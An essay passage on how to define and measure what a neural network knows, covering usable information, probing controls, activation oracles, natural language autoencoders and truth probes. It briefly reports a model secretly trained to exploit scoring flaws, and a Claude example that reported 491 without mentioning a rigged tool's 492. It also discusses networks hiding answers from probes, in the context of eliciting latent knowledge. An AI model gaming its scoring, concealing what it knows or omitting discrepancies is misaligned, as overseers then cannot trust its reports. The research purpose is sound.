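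Any L large enough to include what this probe reads therefore also includes the factors of the 617-digit number, whatever the network did with that number. The definition was meant to exclude knowledge that is infeasible to compute, but because it takes the logarithm of the running time, an impossibly long computation counts only as much as a slightly longer program.

The same problem arises with the encrypted book. If the key has 128 bits, a program can either try every key or include the right one, and each option adds about 128 to its score. The encrypted copy scores higher than the plain one, as it should, but the difference is tiny compared with the length of the probe.

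For any particular 617-digit number, a program can also meet the definition by storing the number (about 2,050 bits) with its answer and giving no answer for any other number. Demski notices this loophole, and also worries that the definition excludes too much, since a program that is right 95% of the time doesn't count. The invented probe, which is right 90% of the time, would fail for the same reason.

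Demski worries less about including too much, because a reporter that told people more than the model knew would do no harm. That is reasonable if the reporter is feasible to run. But if L-knowledge includes the results of 2¹⁰⁰ divisions, no one can build a reporter that passes on all of it. Including too much is also as bad as including too little when we are deciding whether a network believes something.

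### Two repairs

The simplest repair is to require *T* to be no larger than the model's own running time. A large model might do 10¹⁴ operations in a forward pass on a 60-digit number, so this cap rules out trial division but not better methods. Common programs factor 60-digit numbers in seconds on an ordinary computer, which is less work than the forward pass, so the network would still count as knowing factors it never computed. For 617-digit numbers, the cap excludes every known general method, since even the number field sieve needs about 10³⁵ steps. It still allows the program with the encryption key inside, which runs quickly.

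The other repair is to count only the computation the trace saves compared with starting from the input. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, similarly justify their definition of a proof that conveys no extra knowledge by saying that it should reveal nothing that would help the verifier "compute anything much faster than before". For a network, the test is whether computing the answer takes much less work with its activations than with the input alone.

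This criterion rules out all the bad cases so far. Trial division works equally well from the input, so running it on the activations saves no work. A program that decrypts the book saves none either if the book was the input, and neither does a program that stores the answer for a single number. But if a network had somehow found a factor and left its digits in the activations, reading them would save an enormous amount of work.

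The saving has to be in time, among programs of limited length, and not in *K* + log *T*. By that score, reading a stored answer with the 80,014-point probe would be worse than factoring the number by trial division. Suppose instead that every program can be up to a million bits long. The probe needs about 20,000 steps, and the fastest known way to get the answer from the 617-digit input takes about 10³⁵, so the activations save a factor of about 5 × 10³⁰. (How to limit a probe's power in practice is a separate problem.)

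Savings are a poor test for easy propositions. Anyone can see from the last digit whether a number is even, so a network that computed this and relied on it would save a reader nothing. The test is more useful for hard propositions, but it doesn't settle every case. If the invented probe used the leading digits of the product, a short program could get the same 90% from the input, and the saving would be close to zero. That would show that the network had not made the factor available, but not whether it had registered the size cue itself or merely passed on the digits for the probe to use.

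### When a reader exists but nobody can find it

All these definitions depend on whether a suitable program exists, but a researcher also has to find it. For Schnorr's protocol, the proof that an extractor exists also describes how to build it, while the definition of L-knowledge gives no such instructions. The search that explains the formula takes about 2ᴸ steps and needs some way to recognise a correct program.

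An efficient program may be able to extract an answer that a trained probe would miss. Suppose a network has computed whether the smaller prime factor of its input ends in 3, and stores the answer as a 0 or 1. Before storing the bit, the network either flips it or leaves it alone, according to a pseudorandom rule that depends on the input and on a 128-bit key in the network's parameters. A short, fast program that contains the key can recover the answer with much less work than computing it from the input. But if the rule is secure, an ordinary probe trained on a million labelled examples would do no better than chance, and a researcher relying on it would wrongly conclude that the network did not have the answer.

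Demski sees a related problem in the worst-case approach to eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano and colleagues allow for cases where the correct translation is arbitrarily complex to compute. Demski argues that this makes the problem intractable, so anyone who hopes to solve it has to show that such cases can't arise. A translation might also be infeasible to find, even if it is easy to run.

Paul Christiano replied that the translator can be arbitrarily complex in absolute terms, but probably not relative to the predictor. If so, training the two together might not be much harder than training the predictor alone. The argument depends on what counts as knowledge, and Christiano wants to say that a model knows something only if it uses that information to do better at its task. The reporter's complexity would then not need to exceed that of the part of the predictor that uses the information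 by more than an amount that depends only on the human model.

If the network later uses the answer stored in the scrambled bit, it has to unscramble the bit first, so the key and the method are already in the network. A researcher who found that step could copy it instead of guessing the key. If the network never unscrambles the bit, then on Christiano's view it doesn't know the answer, and a reporter doesn't have to recover it. For the same reason, the owner of the encrypted book doesn't know SuperSort.

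This is an unproven hope. Training rewards the predictor for accurate predictions, but nothing comparable rewards a translator for being right where people can't label the answers. Limiting the translator's complexity also doesn't ensure that training will produce the translator rather than the human simulator.

Christiano concedes that this notion of knowledge is not well defined, and calls this the main way the problem is ill defined. For now, he would work on cases where the model obviously knows the answer, and leave borderline cases until a method handles all the clear ones. He adds that arguments that the problem is impossible tend to rely on cases where it isn't clear that the model knows anything. If someone found a clear case that no method could solve, he would want to revise the problem statement. Demski agrees that borderline cases can wait, but prefers to start from a definition,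 because a good enough definition of knowledge might lead fairly directly to a way of extracting it.

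## How much of the work the probe does itself

Judging activations by the computation they save a reader also helps with an older argument about waterfalls. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any physical process carries out almost any computation if someone interprets its states in the right way. Aaronson explains how this would work for a waterfall, where the laws of physics take different starting states to different final states. Suppose an observer picks a thousand chess positions, uses each one to label a starting state, and labels the resulting final state with a good move in that position. Under this interpretation the waterfall plays chess, and with other labels it factors numbers. Searle concluded that a computation has only the meaning an observer gives it, so a mind can't simply be a computation.

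Aaronson imagines someone trying to play chess using a waterfall. Given a new position, the player would need one procedure to choose the waterfall's starting state and another to turn its final state into a move. It is hard to see how these procedures could work without finding the move themselves. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that can consult a waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't consult one and needs about as much time and memory. If he is right, the waterfall doesn't help compute the move, whoever interprets it.

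This is only a conjecture, and falling water might save some work. Aaronson admits that nobody could be sure without knowing the physics of waterfalls in detail. A waterfall moves a vast number of droplets in seconds, and a computer would take far longer to simulate them, so the waterfall would be a great help in answering questions about its own droplets. It could also supply random numbers, which some chess programs use. But a computer can produce numbers that are random enough for chess with very little computation, and nobody knows how to turn a question about chess into one about droplets. The saving may therefore not be exactly zero, but that is no reason to think that the waterfall plays chess.

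The answer also depends on how someone writes down the waterfall's states, since a description could already contain the best chess move. Similarly, factoring would take no work if numbers always came written as products of primes. Aaronson replies that every computational problem includes a choice of how to write its inputs and outputs. If writing down the waterfall's states took a chess engine, the problem would no longer be only about waterfalls.

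Complexity theorists face a similar difficulty in defining the hardest problems in P. They count a problem as one of the hardest if a restricted program could solve any other problem in P by consulting a solver for it. The restriction might be, for example, that the program's working memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If any efficient program were allowed, every problem in P would qualify, because an efficient program can solve any of them without consulting anything. Aaronson concludes that calling two computations equivalent is meaningful only if the translation between them is too weak to do either computation itself.

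### The probe as an interpreter

A probe interprets activations much as the observer interprets the waterfall. Training searches for an interpretation of the activations that gives the right answers on the labelled examples. If the input can be recovered from the activations, a powerful enough probe can almost always find one. L-knowledge had the same weakness, because it allowed readers that did trial division. Paul Christiano has proposed a related condition, that attributing knowledge to a system must not itself involve doing the hard work.

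Researchers often restrict themselves to linear probes, which compute a weighted sum, assuming that such a simple program can't do much by itself. In the factoring experiment this restriction isn't enough. Using the size cue means answering "yes" when the product is below some threshold. A number is a weighted sum of its digits (1591 is 1 × 1000 + 5 × 100 + 9 × 10 + 1), so a linear probe can compare it with a threshold. If the activations carry the digits in a suitable form, the probe can reach 90% even if the network does no further computation. The experimenter could check for this by training the same probe directly on the digits.

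### Why Shannon information does not help

Claude Shannon's information theory can't separate the network's work from the probe's. It uses mutual information, which measures how much a signal reduces the uncertainty of a reader with unlimited computation. A theorem called the data-processing inequality implies that no calculation on a signal can increase its mutual information with a proposition. Since a network calculates its activations from its input, the activations contain no more of this information about the proposition than the input does.

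*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proves that the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google, contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. The proof makes the mild assumption that no two sentences produce identical activations, so a probe with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from the activations and work out the property from it. In the factoring experiment, the input contains one full bit of information about the answer, and any network that gives different products different activations preserves the whole bit, even if its parameters are random.

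The success of an unlimited probe therefore shows nothing about the network, as Pimentel and colleagues accept. Other researchers had asked whether an accurate probe shows that the activations encode a grammatical property or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues answer that there is no difference in terms of mutual information. They recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the best estimate of the mutual information. But they add that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, not about BERT. They urge researchers to study how easy information is to extract, though they don't define ease of extraction.

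Measurements by Pimentel and colleagues show how far real probes are from unlimited ones. The researchers compared BERT's activations with fastText, which assigns each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. In theory, BERT's activations must contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech, because they determine which word it is. But the estimates were higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to limited training data. In practice, an experiment measures what a particular type of probe can learn to extract from a limited number of examples.

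### Usable information

A measure that takes the reader's limits into account comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They start with a class *V* of readers, such as all linear probes. Each reader sees a signal *X* and assigns probabilities to the possible values of *Y*, the quantity it has to predict. The uncertainty that remains for the class, H_V(Y | X), is the lowest average of log₂(1/*p*) that any reader in the class can achieve, where *p* is the probability it gave to the true value. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for readers who don't see the signal. The *usable information* in the signal is

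I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If *V* contains every possible reader, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. For smaller classes it still can't be negative, because Xu and colleagues require that readers be able to ignore the signal. It also depends on direction. Two primes contain a lot of usable information about their product for a reader limited to polynomial time, but as far as anyone knows, the product contains much less about the primes.

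Computation can increase usable information. A message encrypted with RSA and its decrypted text contain the same Shannon information, but an ordinary reader can use only the decrypted text. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies their measure to datasets, disagrees, arguing that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is only about wording, since the inequality is a theorem about readers with unlimited computing power.

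The smallest example uses two random bits, *a* and *b*, and the proposition that they differ (their "exclusive or"). A linear probe computes a score, *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c*, and turns it into a probability. The scores for the two true cases, (0, 1) and (1, 0), add up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c*, and so do the scores for the two false cases, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The probe therefore can't give true cases higher scores on average than false ones, whatever its weights. Because the logarithmic penalty rises more for a confident mistake than it falls for an equally confident correct answer, the probe does best by always outputting 0.5. That leaves one bit of uncertainty, the same as without access to *a* and *b*, so the usable information is 0 bits.

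Now suppose a layer of the network computes *a* + *b* − 2 × max(0, *a* + *b* − 1). The result is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they don't. A linear probe that reads this number can give the correct answer a probability arbitrarily close to 1, so the usable information is now 1 bit, as the Shannon information already was before this computation.

A probe's accuracy can obscure whether the network has computed the exclusive or of two bits. A linear probe can apply the rule "answer yes unless both bits are 0", which is right in three cases out of four. So a linear probe chosen for its accuracy could score 75% on the two original bits even if the network had computed nothing. A probe with a hidden layer obscures the difference completely, because it can compute the exclusive or itself and gets 1 bit of information whether or not the network has already computed it.

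Usable information is closely related to epiplexity, but it suits probing better because researchers can use it to compare two signals, the input and the activations, for the same class of readers.

### Controls from the study of grammar

A layer can also make an answer easier to read without being trained to compute it. Suppose the two bits go through a hundred units with random weights, and each unit outputs 0 unless its weighted sum passes a threshold. A linear probe on these units can almost certainly recover whether the bits differ. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers who probed language models for grammar developed several controls for problems like this.

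The most direct check is to run the same probe on an untrained network. Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman did this in 2018 with LSTMs, a type of network that most language models no longer use. Networks with random parameters did surprisingly well on grammatical tasks when the probe had plenty of training examples, but not when it had few. This is probably because a random network still preserves which word is which, so a probe with enough examples can learn each word's usual part of speech. A higher score for the trained network does not show what training added. In the factoring experiment, training on text might make digits easier to read, so the trained network would score higher even if both networks only passed the digits along.

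In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks*, which measure how well a probe can memorise. They gave every word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe to predict it. Knowing grammar doesn't help, so the probe has to memorise each word's label. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang preferred selective probes, and found that the choice of probe could change the conclusion. A linear probe identified parts of speech more accurately from the second layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, than from a layer that represents each word without its context. A less selective probe with a hidden layer showed no such advantage.

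Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity rewards probes for being bad at memorising, even though memory is an important part of knowing a language. They also think the ELMo result shows only that the second layer makes the information more accessible, which a weaker probe should detect.

A more serious limitation of control tasks is that they can show when a probe has memorised the answers, but not when it has calculated them from the input. If every number in the factoring test is new, memorising random labels doesn't help, and any probe will score about 50% on the control task. The invented probe would therefore have a selectivity of 40 percentage points even if it had applied the size cue entirely by itself.

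In 2020 Elena Voita and Ivan Titov suggested measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a batch of labels in full. Both then train the same probe on that batch and use its predictions to compress the next one, and they repeat this until the receiver has every label. The total number of bits sent is the *description length*. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) notes that this approach leads to the usual training objective and some variants of it, so it changes little about how researchers train a probe.

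Suppose two networks each have a probe that ends up 90% accurate on 10,000 yes-or-no labels. One probe needs 1,000 examples before it does better than chance, and then immediately reaches 90%. Encoding the first 1,000 labels takes 1,000 bits and the rest take about 0.47 bits each, for a total description length of about 5,200 bits. The other probe needs 5,000 examples, for a total of about 7,300 bits. The answer is much easier to learn from the first network's activations, even though the final accuracies are the same. Voita and Titov reported that accuracy sometimes differed little between trained and random networks, or between real grammatical labels and random ones, while description length differed clearly. But a short description does not show that the network made the answer easier to learn, because it might be just as easy to learn from the input.

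*Conditional probing*, which Hewitt and three colleagues proposed in 2021, makes this comparison part of the measurement. It gives the reader a baseline signal *B*, such as the input, and asks how much the activations *X* add:

I_V(X → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, X).

In the factoring experiment, the digits alone would reduce a linear reader's uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.47. If the activations only repeated the digits, the uncertainty would stay at 0.47 and the measure would correctly be 0. For the exclusive or, the measure would be 1 bit. Hewitt and colleagues used a representation of each word without its context as their baseline, and found that parts of speech were accessible in deeper layers than earlier experiments had suggested. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) still uses this measure, under the name "usable conditional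 information".

Conditional probing is the best of these controls for a calculated proposition, but a result of 0, like a saving of zero, doesn't show whether the network registered the size cue itself. Nor does a positive result show that the network learned to compute the answer, since the random layer in the exclusive-or case would also produce one. The baseline also has to be in a form the probe can use. Otherwise a network that only rewrites its input in a more convenient form will seem to have computed something.

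### Language models that describe activations

Some recent probes are as powerful as the networks they read. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a copy of the target model to do this. Each prompt contains placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this statement true?" After the copy's second layer, they add the target's activations, suitably scaled, to those of the placeholders. The training set of about a million examples includes questions about the target's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and requests to predict the words before or after the point where they took the activations.

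An oracle can answer correctly without learning anything about what the target did. It may reconstruct the target's input from the activations and answer from that text, which researchers call *text inversion*. It may also rely on facts from its own training. In both cases the oracle may work out the answer itself, as the interpreter works out the chess moves in the waterfall argument.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested both possibilities on models with about 8 billion parameters, using questions from earlier work, such as which currency a country uses. A verbaliser, their term for a model that puts activations into words, answered correctly 64% of the time when it read activations from Llama. An ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the text also scored 64%. With Ministral, the copy that saw only the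 text scored 68% and the verbaliser scored 61%.

Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and had an ordinary copy of Llama answer from the reconstruction. This method scored 82% on currencies, against 79% for the verbaliser, and 76% on athletes' sports, against 84%. Reconstructing the text could therefore account for most of the verbaliser's success on these questions, but Li and colleagues did not show that verbalisers work this way.

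Li and colleagues trained target models on facts about people who did not exist. When a person's country and tastes fitted their name, verbalisers could often guess these attributes. When they shuffled the attributes among the people, the trained verbaliser scored at most 8% on any attribute. Verbalisers that read these activations did better when graded on the original attributes than on the shuffled ones, even though the target had learned only the shuffled ones. When the attributes were also made up, accuracy was zero.

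Finally, they trained the verbaliser, but not the target, on the facts. A verbaliser that reported only what was in the activations should have done no better than chance. Yet it answered correctly for 12% to 45% of the people, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of the correct answers could be luck, but luck is unlikely to explain 45%. The verbaliser probably recognised the names and supplied the facts itself.

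Karvonen and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a similar test. They trained target models on six facts about each of 100 invented people, then gave them only the words "My name is" and a name. The oracle came from the original model and had never seen the facts. For three open models, it answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, it answered 35% correctly. Guesswork can explain part of these scores, but the rest could plausibly have come only from the activations, because neither the text nor the oracle's parameters contained the facts. These results differ less from those of Li and colleagues than they seem to, because Li and colleagues' score of zero was for made-up attributes, while Karvonen and colleagues used real foods and games and trained their oracles on more varied data.

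This design works well for remembered facts, because researchers can keep them out of the reader's training. They can't withhold a proposition that follows from the input in this way, because a powerful reader that can reconstruct the question can also work out the answer, unless the question is too hard for it.

### Turning activations into text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach and trains two models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for reducing the squared error of the reconstruction. The best pairs account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Nobody asks the describing model a question, so it has no leading question from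 which to guess an answer.

In one of their examples, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a simple arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had computed 491 before it used the tool. This alone would be weak evidence, because the describer is also a language model and could have solved the problem itself if the activation contained it. A separate analysis makes the case much stronger, because it traced Claude's answer to internal features for numbers ending in 91 that were active while Claude read the problem.

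Successful reconstruction does not show that a description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Before its main training, the describer normally learns from plausible summaries written by Claude. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a test from the summer of 2026, instead used false summaries written by Claude to train a pair of models for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. This pair accounted for 68% of the variation, compared with 70% for a normal pair, although fewer than 1% of its claims fitted the text.

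The experimenters suggest that the false descriptions still contained a little useful, true information, since they nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. Even the normal pair's claims matched the text only 7.6% of the time. For the pair that Anthropic trained for Opus 4.6, 64% of its claims about general themes and 24% of its claims about details matched the text, yet its reconstructions were less accurate. Reconstruction accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a pair's descriptions are true.

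The describer may also draw on its own parameters. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that developers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. The descriptions sometimes named the fictional Oxford study from which the model had learned about those flaws. But the describer began as a copy of the same model, so its parameters already contained the study. This is a minor problem for an investigator who wants to know what the model has learned, but a serious one for someone who wants to know what a particular activation contained.

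In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to make text inversion less useful during training. They had Claude split a model's chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the activations. Training on these questions raised an overall score, on which chance is 0, from 0.24 to 0.31, and further changes raised it to 0.44. On one task, explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, even the earlier type of oracle did better than the target model with the full text, as long as the oracle saw activations from the last 50 tokens and not just one.

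This is some evidence that oracles can find more than the text makes obvious. But Bauer and colleagues still found that the oracles often made false claims, and when they trained oracles further on narrow tasks, the oracles never did better than simple linear probes.

### What a simple probe can miss

Using only simple probes limits how much of the work the probe does itself, but a network may believe something and store it in a form that a simple probe can't read. For example, it might represent a proposition's truth by whether two of its activations agree. A linear probe would get 0 bits from those activations, even if everything the network did afterwards depended on whether they agreed.

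The exclusive-or case shows why this is hard to settle by probing alone. The table gives the usable information about whether two random input bits differ.

| What the activations contain | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| The two input bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The answer, stored directly | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A random bit, and a second bit that differs from it exactly when the answer is "yes" | 0 bits | 1 bit |

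The first and last rows are identical, so neither probe can distinguish a network that has computed nothing from one that has computed the answer and stored it in a scrambled form. The input bits fit the description in the last row, since *b* differs from *a* exactly when the answer is "yes".

For harder propositions, a researcher can tell whether a probe is reading an answer the network stored or computing the answer itself. Suppose the experimenter removes the size cue and every other cue from the factoring test. As far as anyone knows, no feasible probe could then do better than chance from the 617-digit product alone, however many layers it had. If the network had somehow found the answer and stored it as the agreement of two activations, a probe with a hidden layer could read it from those activations but not from the input. So for a hard enough proposition, a researcher can safely use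 a powerful probe, even a language model, instead of insisting on a linear one and risking missing a belief.

A probe should therefore be too weak to compute the answer from the input but otherwise as powerful as possible. This applies Aaronson's condition on translations to probes. The condition is easiest to meet for the propositions that are hardest to compute. For a proposition as easy to compute as an exclusive or, only the simplest probes meet it.

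A more powerful probe needs more labelled examples, and it can find cues that the experimenter has overlooked, so the same probe also has to fail when trained on the input. If it fails on the activations, the network might still have computed the answer and scrambled it with a secret key.

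## What truth probes have been found to measure

Most experiments with truth probes use facts that the model could have learned from its training text, such as which country a city is in. A small probe can't compute Surat's location from the letters of its name, so if it succeeds on cities that were not in its own training set, the network probably supplied the fact. It is harder to tell which property of the sentence the probe detects, because true sentences about cities are also likely sentences, and nearly everyone agrees with them.

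### Building a probe from labelled statements

The usual method starts with statements that people have labelled true or false. The researcher runs each one through the model and records the activations at one layer for the last token. In these models, a token's activations depend only on the text up to that token, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole statement. The researcher then fits the probe to predict the labels from these activations and tests it on other statements, preferably about a different subject.

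Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell did this in 2023 with 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. They trained each probe on five of these subjects and tested it on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on Meta's LLaMA 30b and got accuracies from 69% to 97%. (The highest scores came from an extra set of statements about capitals, which overlapped with the ones about cities.)

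A simpler probe comes from Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*. They average the activations over the true statements, do the same for the false ones, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

The probe's reading for a statement is σ(θ · *h*), where *h* is the statement's activations minus the average over all statements. Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for an equal number of false ones. Then θ would be (2, 0), and the second activation would not affect the reading. A statement with activations (2.5, 4) would have *h* = (0.5, 3), so its reading would be σ(1), or about 0.73.

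The number a probe outputs is not necessarily the model's credence. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can forecast well by reversing the uncle's predictions, but those forecasts are not the uncle's opinions.

### Probing without labels

Labels restrict a probe's training to claims people can already judge. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) train a probe without labels by using the fact that a claim and its negation can't both be true. For each yes-or-no question, they write two texts, *x*⁺ with the answer "Yes" and *x*⁻ with the answer "No", and look for a probe whose readings for the two add up to 1.

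The texts differ most obviously in their last word. To hide this difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. They then train a linear probe *p* to minimise the average over all questions of

[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))².

The squared bracket is zero when the two readings add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also make it zero, so the other term adds a penalty that grows with the smaller reading. For example, readings of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two readings of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

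The formula doesn't determine whether a high reading means "yes" or "no". Burns and colleagues counted whichever interpretation scored better, so a probe couldn't score below 50%. Across five models and ten datasets, their probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that half of them were "yes", and 83.7% for probes trained with labels.

They also put wrongly answered questions in front of each test question. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of the probe on its activations did not fall (82.1% before and 83.8% after), which looked like early evidence that a probe could recover knowledge that was missing from a model's answers.

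However, the method can't recover credences. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that readings of 0.6 and 0.4 give a training loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards extreme readings, even when the model is unsure.

### Four standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that a representation inside a model should meet before anyone calls it a belief:

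- **Accuracy:** its readings are mostly right on claims that the model can be expected to know.
- **Coherence:** its readings fit together across negations, combinations and rewordings of a claim.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works for different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it in deciding what to output.

Tests of use usually involve changing the activations and need a separate discussion. Representations can meet each standard to different degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein argue that none is enough alone.

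They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, but thought reasonableness was too hard to test. This choice matters for claims that take too much computation to settle. In the factoring test, the smaller prime ends in 3 for half of the numbers, so a reasonable credence that it does for any one of them is 0.5. The accuracy requirement doesn't assess that credence, because nobody expects the model to know the answer. The uniformity requirement is partly for convenience. A model that tracked the truth in a different way for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not find them with one probe.

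### True sentences and likely ones

A model trained to predict text has to represent how likely a sentence is, so a probe meant to detect truth could easily be measuring likelihood instead. Marks and Tegmark separated the two in Meta's LLaMA-2 models with negated sentences. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although "France" makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and the model's log probability was 0.85 for plain statements about cities but −0.63 for negated ones, and −0.89 for negated statements about Spanish vocabulary.

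They also trained probes on 10,000 texts that were not factual claims and ended in either a very likely or a fairly unlikely token. These probes did well on plain vocabulary statements but worse than chance on some of the sets where likelihood did not match truth. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were over 95% accurate on plain vocabulary statements. Together, these results are good evidence that the larger models represented something besides likelihood that quite different subjects had in common.

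In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false statements about "larger" was opposite to the one for "smaller", but in the 70-billion-parameter model the two directions agreed. Marks and Tegmark suggest that less capable models, and earlier layers, may represent something like close association. Beijing and China, for example, are closely associated both in the true statement that Beijing is in China and in the false statement that it is not.

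Levinstein and Herrmann had already found that their probes handled negation poorly. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions of such facts. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18%, so the probes did respond to negation, but much less than they should have. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised the scores on negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

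Better training sets can rule out some of the other properties a probe might be detecting, but not all. Levinstein and Herrmann list several, including "true and commonly believed" and "true and socially acceptable to assert". Researchers can label only claims that people agree on, and for those claims such properties coincide with truth. If the labels contain popular errors, a probe for popular opinion would fit them better than a probe for truth, just as a reporter that imitates people would fit them better than an honest one. Marks and Tegmark concede that their data can't separate truth from common belief.

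*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-layer network trained on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. Recognising that a text has been accurate so far therefore helps the network predict the rest. The network first memorised individual facts, and much later learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly. A direction learned this way might encode agreement with what reliable texts usually say, which makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that truth probes measure common opinion. The direction would also depend on facts the network had already stored, so there is no reason to expect it to classify a claim correctly when the network has neither stored nor computed whether the claim is true.

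### Answers that a model can rank but not produce

Likelihood also fails to explain some results about obscure facts. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's knowledge of a fact as the fraction of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can use its activations. A model has *hidden knowledge* if some internal score ranks answers better than every external score.

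They tested models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They trained a linear probe on separate questions to predict whether an answer was correct. On average, the probe's score for knowledge was 40% higher than the best external method's. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

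One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, perhaps because BMW makes an engine called the B58. There were two correct and four incorrect candidates, and so eight pairs. The model's output probabilities put three of the pairs in the right order, asking the model whether each answer was true put five in the right order, and the probe got all eight. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. (Under somewhat stricter conditions the figure was 7.2%.)

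This resembles the difference between checking that 43 × 37 is 1591 and finding the factors of 1591, except that the model has trouble recalling the answer rather than calculating it. In these cases, the probe was not measuring how likely the model was to give the answer.

It is less clear that the model believed the answers. In the Volvo example, the probe gave the top-ranked answer, "Volvo Buses", a reading of only 0.465, so it would have rejected all six answers if the researchers had used it to classify each as true or false. Gekhman and colleagues also added the correct answer by hand whenever the model failed to produce it. A useful control would be to add wrong names that the model had never produced and check that the probe ranks them low.

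They make a related criticism of ordinary truth probes. A model may represent its uncertainty about an answer, and a probe can then classify the answer as wrong even though the model does not represent the right one. Ranking many answers to the same question is a harder test.

### What consistency leaves open

A probe can satisfy the formula of Burns and colleagues perfectly without tracking truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as having an even number of letters, let *f* be 1 if a question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with *p*(*x*⁺) = *f* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *f* makes both terms of the formula zero.

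In the factoring test, a probe that answered "yes" for every product below some size would also score perfectly. Requiring the probe to obey all the laws of probability would not rule out the size cue either. Among the products in a given size range, the fractions whose smaller factor ends in 1, 3, 7 and 9 add up to 1 and obey every other law, so a rule of thumb based on size can supply perfectly coherent credences.

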